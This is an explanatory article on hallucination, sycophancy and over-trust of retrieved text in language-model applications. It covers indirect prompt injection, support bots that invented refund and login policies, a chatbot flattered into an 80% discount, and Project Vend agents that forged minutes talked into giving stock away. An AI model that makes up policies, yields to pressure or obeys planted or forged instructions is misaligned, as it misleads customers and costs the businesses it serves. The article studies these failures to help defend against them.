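# Hallucination under pressure and over-trust of retrieved text in language-model applications

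## How a language-model application works and where it can be misled

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A language-model application is ordinary software that uses such a model, such as a shop's support chat, a coding assistant or a program that sorts a company's email. Many of these applications also let the model take actions, such as sending a message, installing software or refunding a purchase, so a false sentence from the model can lead to an unintended payment.

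Language models sometimes invent an answer, especially when a user insists or asks about something that does not exist. They also often treat text the application has retrieved as true, or as instructions to follow.

### One request from start to finish

For example, a customer might write to an online shop's support assistant that her kettle stopped working after five weeks and she wants her money back.

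The application begins the model's input with the shop developer's standing instructions to be polite, follow the refund policy and refund only within thirty days of purchase. It then searches the shop's help pages for passages that match the customer's message and adds the best matches, perhaps the refund policy and an old notice about faulty kettles. Developers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and use it so that a model can answer from documents it never saw in training. The application also adds the customer's message and any earlier messages between her and the assistant. All the text that the model reads before it replies makes up its context window.

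The model then generates text, which may include a reply to the customer, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as a £40 refund for a particular order. The application's code, not the model, carries out the request and usually adds the result to the context window so that the model can take a further step. A model that can act through tools in this way is called an agent.

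A language-model application sends the model text from several sources as a single sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers divide that sequence with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. The tags should also establish priority, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's message and the model treats a tool's output as information rather than instructions. In the paper's experiments, however, models identified the speaker mainly by how a passage sounded rather than by its tag.

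According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, yet developers build applications as if they did. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel, but a context window has no separate channel for instructions.

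### Invention, error and giving way

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture at MIT, use the word more broadly for any false information that a model outputs. Their definition covers rather different failures, which it helps to separate.

Fabrication means inventing a specific thing, such as a date, a policy or a software package. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats this variation as typical of fabrication, because a model that lacks the information gives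 arbitrary answers that often conflict when someone repeats the question.

Unlike a hallucination, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. A salesman lies if he tells a customer that a warranty is still valid when he knows it has run out. Nothing about the three birthdays suggests that the model had the right date and withheld it.

A model can be wrong without inventing anything. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contained everything needed to find the right answer, 1. A likely cause is that models process tokens rather than letters. Kalai and colleagues count this as hallucination too, but it is useful to distinguish such errors from invented facts, because a search engine can supply a missing birthday but doesn't help with a miscount.

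Pressure is anything in the conversation that makes it harder for the model to decline or to hold to an answer. The kettle customer might repeat herself, claim that a manager has already approved the refund, say that she needs an answer in ten minutes, or ask which form to use for the shop's two-year guarantee when the shop has no such guarantee. Sycophancy is adopting or endorsing the user's position because the user holds it. An example is a model that correctly tells the customer that the thirty days are over, then agrees that she is owed the money because she keeps saying so. Abstention is declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known. A model that finds no mention of a two-year guarantee in the shop's documents should abstain or correct the customer, but it often describes the form she asked about.

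### Why models guess

The best-known explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, and it has two stages.

The first concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. Imagine a test made of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones picked at random. Let the model act as judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges statements in this test. In full,

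$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the misjudgement rate, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false responses, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. The last two terms are small in the cases of interest. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and this kind of training tends to push $\delta$ down.

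A model will generate falsehoods wherever it cannot tell true statements from false ones, as with facts that follow no pattern and appear rarely in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Country capitals cause little trouble because they appear very often. This result applies to a model that has completed only the first stage of training, and a finished model can still answer "I don't know".

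Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models often guess instead of abstaining because of how they are tested. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

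Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 at this point, which does not fit its own formula.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Plain right-or-wrong scoring values the same guess at +0.6.

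| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain scoring) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, illustrates the effect on rankings by comparing two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%. Although o4-mini was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, it scored slightly higher on accuracy.

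*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, adds an experiment with four leading models of late 2025. Each model generated two answers, compared them, and abstained if they disagreed. For GPT-5, this safeguard raised the score with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers from 0.05 to 0.28, but lowered plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it. Because the experiment compares ways of scoring and not ways of training, it establishes that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that incentive.

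*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* accepts the point about scoring and adds other causes. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters may reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. Models also lack a mechanism for distinguishing gaps in their knowledge from ambiguity in the question.

A harder problem for the remedy is that a stated penalty may have little effect on how models answer. The four models in the 2026 experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a more detailed test on twelve versions of small open models. Under a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the figure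 rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

Training helped only in part. Moon trained one of the models to follow two thresholds, and when the prompt stated a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions. When the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, it answered over 93%. These are small models, and the result may not carry over to the largest ones. Still, a developer who sees an assistant decline properly in one test should probably not assume that it will decline when the prompt changes slightly.

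Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but when a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test's "hallucination rate" is calculated only on the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported a best rate of 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. In the revised test of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the two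 years are not strictly comparable, but a rate of 4% means that a model can learn to hold back when it does not know the answer.

However, a model that knows more is not necessarily more likely to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 70% of the questions it fails to get right. An application that uses the most knowledgeable model available may still get an invented answer most of the time when the model doesn't know the correct one.

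### Believing a text and obeying it

Retrieved text in the context window creates a second problem, over-trust, which means giving that text more belief or authority than its source warrants. Over-trust takes two forms.

A model can be misled by a false or outdated claim in the text it retrieves. Suppose a shop's help pages still include an old notice giving customers ninety days to return faulty kettles, though the shop withdrew that offer last year. The model reads the notice and tells a customer that she qualifies for a return. No one attacked the system in this case, but someone who can edit the help pages could plant such a notice on purpose. When retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in training, the contradiction is called a knowledge conflict, and the model can follow the text even when the text is wrong.

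The model can also be misled into following instructions in text that the application fetches, which is called indirect prompt injection. Suppose the application also fetches product reviews, and one contains a sentence telling the assistant to issue a credit. A person would find the review strange, but the model may follow the instruction because nothing in the sequence of tokens reliably marks it as written by a stranger. Vissers, in *Real-world attacks on LLM applications*, describes an email assistant that employees trust. An outsider sends one of them a message containing instructions, and the assistant follows them when it processes the inbox.

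The two forms call for different defences. Someone can check a claim against a better source, such as the current policy. An application should not follow an instruction in a product review, even if the rest of the review is accurate. In practice, the two forms can be hard to separate, because a false claim can trigger an action without giving an order. For example, a filter that looks for commands would pass a retrieved note with the false claim that a manager has approved the kettle refund.

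### The confused deputy and the four-step chain

Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for a point in an application where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and where the application ought to check them. The shop has one where a review enters the context window and another where the model's tool call reaches the code that pays refunds. At the first, it is useful to know the text's provenance, the record of where it came from and who could have written it.

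The second boundary matters because the assistant can pay money out of the shop's account, which neither the customer nor the author of a review can do. A program that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf is called a confused deputy. According to The Record, a cyber-security news site, the NCSC wants developers to treat prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem and stop treating it as code injection.

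The NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, for example, a form field. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix. The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and the findings on role tags support that view. If the NCSC is right, developers have to assume that someone will sometimes mislead the model, and decide what it can do when that happens.

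The cases mostly follow the same four steps. First, the model receives a misleading input, which may be the customer's claim that a manager approved the refund, a withdrawn notice, a planted instruction, or a question about something that does not exist. Second, the model produces a wrong output, either a false statement or a tool call it should not have made. Third, code or a person accepts that output without checking it against anything. Fourth, this leads to a wrong action, such as paying the refund. OWASP's *LLM09*, an entry on overreliance in an earlier edition of the software-security foundation's list of risks, places the harm at the third step, when people or systems trust false output without oversight or confirmation.

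The developer also has the most control at that step. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will not guess or follow an instruction that a stranger put in the retrieved text, but a few lines of code can check an order's date against a thirty-day limit and refuse a late refund, whatever the model wrote. Checking is harder when no such record exists, or when the output is advice and only the reader checks it.

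## Support and sales bots that invented policies and discounts

### A refund the airline did not offer

When a bot gives advice, the customer is often the only person in a position to notice a mistake. The customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, did not notice one. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel.

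Moffatt asked the chatbot an ordinary question without pressing it, believed the answer and bought two one-way tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38. An employee told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and the airline refused to pay. The following February, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link.

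Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the claim met all these requirements. The link to the correct page didn't help the airline, because the airline could not explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

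Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The idea of a separate entity comes from Rivers's paraphrase, though later reports sometimes attribute it to the airline. He answered that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for all the information there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. The airline also mentioned its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision leaves open whether a clearly worded term would have protected it.

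Rivers awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (Two of the additions behind the damages are ten dollars out, both in the airline's favour. The correct figure is C$670.88.)

Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the false refund rule may have come from a badly written script. The difference didn't matter to the customer, and in either case, apparently nobody had compared the chatbot's answer with the policy page it linked to.

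### A login rule from "Sam"

The technology is less in doubt in the case of Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant. In April 2025 its users found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", a bot according to Fortune, saying this was intentional. eWeek quotes the email's claim that Cursor worked with one device per subscription "as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such rule.

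The only pressure on the bot here was being asked for a reason it apparently did not have. It made up a plausible policy instead of abstaining or passing the question on.

The email counted as a statement from Cursor because it came from the company's support channel, in answer to a support request, under a human name. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, Reddit users took it as official confirmation of a policy change, and several said they were cancelling their subscriptions, whereas Fortune describes a wave of cancellations, so the size of the loss is unclear. Cursor issued a correction about three hours later. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) attributes the correction to co-founder Michael Truell, who wrote that customers were free to use several machines and blamed "a front-line AI support bot".

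The bot made no tool call and could not cancel anything. Customers took the wrong actions themselves, so a check would have had to come before the email was sent. For example, the application could have required every statement of policy to match a passage in Cursor's published terms, and held the email for an employee when it found no match. Telling the customer that Sam was a bot would have been a weaker safeguard, though it might have made Reddit users slower to treat the email as an announcement.

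### An hour of flattery and a discount code

A British case involved much more persuasion. On 6 February 2026, the owner of a small business asked anonymously on Reddit's UK legal advice forum what to do about a customer who had talked his website's chatbot into an 80% discount. The only account is the owner's, with no version from the customer and no independent record of the chat.

According to the owner, the chatbot answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. and had worked without trouble for more than six months. dev.ua quotes him describing it as a tool that helps customers navigate the site and can also register orders or collect contact details. The customer spent about an hour with it. He got it to show how good it was at percentages, then had it work out percentage discounts on an imaginary order, and acted impressed with the results. The chatbot then generated a code for 25% off,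 and the customer bargained the discount up to 80%.

The customer placed an order of over £8,000. If that was the price before the 80% discount, he would have paid about £1,600. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reports that the owner expected to lose thousands on materials alone. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer gave him three days to honour the order or face a claim in the small claims court.

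The owner thought the chatbot was trying to impress the customer. He was guessing, since he probably could not see how the program worked, but the sequence fits the usual pattern of sycophancy. It also shows that a test with one blunt request can be misleading, because a bot that refuses a demand for 80% off may still offer it after a conversation about arithmetic.

Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was not valid. Hinojosa relies on the same Reddit post, so her account is not an independent source, and she mentions no court ruling.

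The shop had one important check at checkout, which rejected the code because it matched none the shop had issued. But it had no check on the chatbot, which could offer a discount in the shop's name without consulting the list of real codes. The comments field also gave the customer a way to place the order anyway and argue about the price later. If the owner had given the chatbot a tool for creating codes, the checkout would probably have accepted the 80% discount, and he might have learned of it only when he came to fill the order.

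### Authority and reliance

A chatbot's owner can argue that nobody authorised it to give discounts, which may decide whether a contract exists at the lower price. A legal analysis on Mondaq separates the question of whether the bot had the power to change the terms from whether the customer could reasonably rely on what it said. Companies often confuse the two, but a bot's statement can mislead a customer without changing the contract. Moffatt won on reasonable reliance, and Rivers never had to decide whether the chatbot could bind the airline.

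A representative's power to bind a company depends partly on the customer's point of view. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which is what a company has permitted its representative to do, from apparent authority, which is what the company has led a reasonable customer to believe the representative may do. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply apparent authority to chatbots because the company chooses to deploy the bot, brands it and can monitor it, while the customer cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. She considers the objection that liability will discourage companies from using new technology, and replies that it will push them to make their bots more accurate and to keep people reviewing them.

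McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), on American law, reaches a similar conclusion without treating the bot as a legal agent. The law firm compares the bot to a vending machine, or to a dog that fetches beer for its owner, who must pay even for trips he did not authorise. Whether the company is bound depends on whether customers reasonably understand the bot to be its authorised instrument.

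A dispute at a BMW dealership in Toronto shows how strong a customer's position can be after a chatbot makes an offer. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, which draws on reporting by Canada's CBC, says that a bot called Quinn offered Zack Giacomelli $27,162.79 for his 2021 BMW X3, enough to clear what he still owed on it. When he asked for $28,000, the bot replied that this sounded reasonable and suggested he come in that afternoon to settle the deal. Moments later a salesman rang to withdraw the offer, saying that Quinn was an AI chatbot and had made it in error. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, calls the price fair, and nothing about it would have alerted Giacomelli to a mistake. The dealership eventually honoured the original figure. No court ruled on the dispute, so it offers other companies little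 guidance on their legal duties, but it does show the risk of having staff check an offer only after the customer has it in writing.

The British customer is in a much weaker position. He had worked on the chatbot for an hour, the discount was enormous, and the checkout had rejected the code before he placed the order. His reliance looks unreasonable by the standard that Rivers applied, and it is hard to see what he had lost once he had his deposit back. That standard is Canadian, however, and Wong, writing in the British bar's magazine *Counsel*, accepts that no authoritative British ruling exists. He argues that a company that offers a chatbot to customers should owe them a duty of care for the chatbot's careless statements.

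Consumer regulators may act sooner than the courts. In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on AI agents. Its main point, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), is that the business deploying the agent is responsible for breaches of consumer law, not the company that built the model. The CMA asks businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI, to keep people monitoring it and to correct faults quickly, since an agent may repeat the same mistake to thousands of customers before anyone notices. Cooley's examples of a breach include miscalculating a returns deadline. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover.

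DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case in which a consumer organisation sued two doctors whose website chatbot had falsely presented them as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible whatever data the chatbot had drawn on, rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and ordered them to stop making the false claims. The court allowed a further appeal, so the ruling is not final. In California, a 2025 law known as AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

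PYMNTS overstates *Moffatt* when it treats the decision as having established that companies are liable for whatever their AI systems state. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and, as Mondaq points out, does not bind American courts. Rivers also asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care. But he seems to have inferred carelessness from little more than the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it, which supports DLA Piper's suggestion that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, without proof of carelessness. A company that could show how it tested its chatbot might do better.

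A general warning that automated answers may contain mistakes is also unlikely to help a company much. According to Mondaq, a disclaimer is one fact among several, and it counts for less when the company has put the bot inside a customer's own account, let it answer without qualification, and made human staff hard to reach. It is more reasonable for a customer to believe a bot that looks like a member of staff who can settle the matter.

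### The shop that gave away its stock

Project Vend put a model under far more pressure than most shops face. In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told the agent, which they called Claudius, to make a profit. It could research products on the web, keep notes, talk to staff over Slack and change prices at the checkout.

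Staff soon talked Claudius into handing out discount codes. It then let other customers reduce their prices because of those discounts, and it gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and said it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also invented details unprompted, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

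Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests. This explanation seems plausible, since a discount looks like a harmless request, but the experiment could not test it.

When Claudius cut a price at the checkout, the new price applied at once without an employee's approval, so it hardly mattered whether customers could rely on the agent's words. The checkout code lacked a rule against selling below cost.

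A second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes how the company moved its agent, Claudius, to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. It still had no access to a payment interface, so that it would always go to a person before buying anything.

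After Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full value of each sale. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money despite Seymour. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses, so Seymour was a poor check on Claudius.

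The controls may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so Claudius faced less pressure as its defences improved. It also remained easy to mislead about who was in charge. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular choice. Claudius accepted this and, after some further confusion, announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, so the people running the project had to step in.

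Anthropic then let people outside the company use the shop. In *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, reprinted in the Greek newspaper To Vima, Stern (2025) describes its three weeks in the Wall Street Journal newsroom. The first version, on the older Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last one day. Her colleague Rob Barry made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity and told Claudius that it was breaking the rule and must stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all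 away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red.

The second version had the newer model and Seymour Cash, and for a while it refused price cuts. Long came back with forged documents. A PDF presented the shop as a public-benefit corporation meant to bring fun to the newspaper's staff. Minutes of a board meeting that never took place recorded a decision to suspend Seymour's power to approve decisions and all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, and after the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the loss of its authority and everything was free again.

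Both agents accepted a PDF as proof of what the company had decided, although its only source was a customer who stood to gain from it. A message to Andon Labs, which ran the setup, would have exposed the forgery. Checking a fixed list of the people allowed to change the shop's rules, kept where customers could not edit it, would have exposed it too.

Anthropic and Andon also suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up with so much conversation. This fits a remark by Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson in Fortune (2026) that the agent is very good with a single task but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team responsible for the experiment, said the model also had fewer guardrails than the ones the public uses. These explanations don't separate the effect of a long history from that of a persistent colleague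 or a convincing PDF. Separating them would take a controlled experiment in which only the pressure changes.

A checkout that blocks sales below cost would have stopped the giveaways, whether the customer had flattered the agent, invented a rule or forged the minutes. Human approval is less certain. Anthropic kept the agent away from the payment interface so that a person would have to approve every purchase, but the PlayStation still arrived. Because this was an experiment, the person may well have let the order through to see what would happen, but an employee who approves an agent's orders all day could easily let one through by mistake.

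## An experiment on what user pressure does to correct answers

### From "are you sure?" to controlled pressure

Laban and colleagues describe the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (2023). A model answered a classification question, and a scripted user then challenged the answer. Some challenges gave no reason, such as "Are you absolutely certain about that?", while others added that a teacher disagreed or that the user had a doctorate in linguistics. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues report in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) that the models in this experiment changed 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

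A single rate like this combines cases where a model abandons a right answer with cases where it corrects a wrong one. Fanous and colleagues counted these separately in SycEval (2025), a set of mathematical and medical questions with four objections of increasing strength: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. But according to *FIGS* (2026), a paper on another sycophancy test, SycEval's overall rate still includes both kinds of change, so a model that admits a real mistake is scored as more sycophantic.

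SycEval also reported that an objection made before the model answered was more effective than one made afterwards. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, at the two weakest levels, only the early objection named a particular answer. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the later one was more effective in three of their five tests. Gupta and colleagues used small open models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones, but the flaw was in SycEval's script and would affect any model.

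### Two hundred questions and thirteen kinds of pressure

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, varied the question, the model and the form of pressure while keeping the core of the simulated user's script fixed. They used 200 questions, 50 each on common facts, reasoning problems, open questions and mental health. Each question comes with an answer that the user pushes. If the question has a right answer, the user pushes a wrong one, such as that water boils at 110°C or that Lyon is the capital of France. Otherwise, the user pushes an opinion or a choice, such as taking a warm bath this evening rather than a slow walk.

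Each conversation has four turns. The user first asks the question without hinting at an answer. He then says he is fairly sure that the answer is X, brings up X again, and asks the model to confirm it plainly. In one of the thirteen conditions he says nothing else. In the other twelve he adds a sentence before each push. In eight of these he uses a fallacy, such as claiming twenty years of study, saying that everyone else agrees, or insisting that the model has already agreed. In the other four he expresses a feeling, such as joy or despair.

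The researchers ran the full experiment on eight models from eight developers with reasoning switched off, so the models could not work through a problem in separate text before replying. They then repeated it with two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at maximum reasoning. They collected 103,939 replies in September 2026.

Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether each reply committed to the correct answer, the pushed answer, something else or nothing. They agreed on at least 95.7% of replies for every model and setting, and the main analysis uses only those replies. Three people labelled a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts, and their majority matched the judges' shared verdict in 118 of 120 cases. In another 60 cases, where the judges disagreed about whether the model had given way, the people agreed with each judge about equally often, so those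 replies were probably ambiguous.

The main measure is adoption, the share of conversations in which the model endorses the answer the user is pushing at turn 4. It excludes conversations in which the model already endorsed that answer at turn 1, before any pressure. A model that gives way at turn 2 but recovers by turn 4 counts as having held its position. If giving way at any turn counts, overall adoption rises only from 13.2% to 16.5%, but for GPT-5.6 Luna on the hardest kind of puzzle it rises from 12.5% to 59.8%. The any-turn figure is more relevant to an agent that can issue refunds, because the agent might make the tool call at turn 2 and correct itself only after the refund has gone through.

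### How much work it takes to refute the user

Yang and colleagues expected models to give way more often when the user's claim was harder to check. They measured this difficulty, the verification cost, with logic puzzles. Here is a small example. Anna, Ben and Carla live in a row of three houses, and each has a different pet: a cat, a dog or a fish. There are four clues:

- Anna lives in the house on the left.
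- Ben lives in the middle house.
- Ben has the fish.
- The cat lives somewhere to the left of the dog.

If the user insists that Ben has the dog, the model can refute the claim with the single clue that Ben has the fish. If the user insists that Carla has the cat, the model has to combine three clues, because no two are enough to rule the claim out. Ben has the fish, so Anna would have to have the dog. But the cat has to live to the left of the dog, and Anna lives at the left end of the row.

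The verification cost of a false claim $a$ is the size of the smallest group of clues that contradicts it. If $C$ is the full set of clues,

$$\min\nolimits_k(a) = \min\{\,|S| : S \subseteq C,\ S \cup \{a\} \text{ has no solution}\,\}$$

The claim about Ben costs 1 and the claim about Carla costs 3, although both concern the same puzzle.

The experiment used twelve larger puzzles, with up to seven houses and 33 clues, and two questions about each. One clue was enough to refute the pushed answer to the shallow question, while refuting the pushed answer to the deep question took 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues. Both questions came with the same list of clues, so the length of the text cannot explain a difference between them. All eight models adopted the pushed answer more often on the deep question, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points. Pooled across models, adoption rose from 6.4% when one clue was enough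 to 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. The depth at which adoption began to rise varied by model. GLM-5.2's rate rose from 13.2% at four clues to 66.7% at eight, while Claude Sonnet 5's stayed near zero through eight and reached 29.7% at twelve.

Deep questions are also harder to solve, so the effect might come from difficulty in general. The systems of linear equations help separate depth from difficulty, because solving eight equations with eight unknowns takes a lot of work but checking a proposed solution usually takes one substitution. The per-model results work out to about 6% adoption on these systems, close to the rate for shallow puzzles. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of them without reasoning, yet it endorsed the user's false solution at turn 4 in only 1.2% of conversations, though it did so at some point in 27.6%. Apparently, a model can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one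 if the check is short.

| Kind of question | Adoption across eight models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that one lookup can settle | 1.3% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| Shallow puzzles | 6.4% | 0.0% to 20.0% |
| Linear equations | about 6% | 0.0% to 15.0% |
| Deep puzzles | 29.7% | 10.5% to 57.8% |
| Quantities nobody knows | 8.0% | 0.0% to 35.6% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% | 0.4% to 51.4% |
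| Personal choices | 77.0% | 38.6% to 99.5% |

The 77.0% for personal choices is not an error rate, because it isn't wrong to tell someone to have a bath, and a user who has said three times that he wants one has given the model a decent reason to recommend it. Yang and colleagues attribute the high rate to the lack of a guardrail, their term for a trained rule that the model would break by agreeing with the user. Giving an exact figure for something nobody has measured breaks a rule about truthfulness, and taking sides on abortion breaks one about neutrality, but recommending a bath breaks no rule. This explanation is plausible, though they assigned guardrails by kind of question and did not examine the models' training.

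The 25 questions about unknown quantities are closer to the case of the customer who asks about a guarantee the shop never offered, because 12 of them concern things that do not exist, such as the core of an invented planet. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 never endorsed the user's figure at turn 4 on these questions, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in more than a third of conversations. A developer who wants an assistant to admit that something does not exist therefore has good reason to compare models on this behavior.

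### Comparing the question, the model and the tactic

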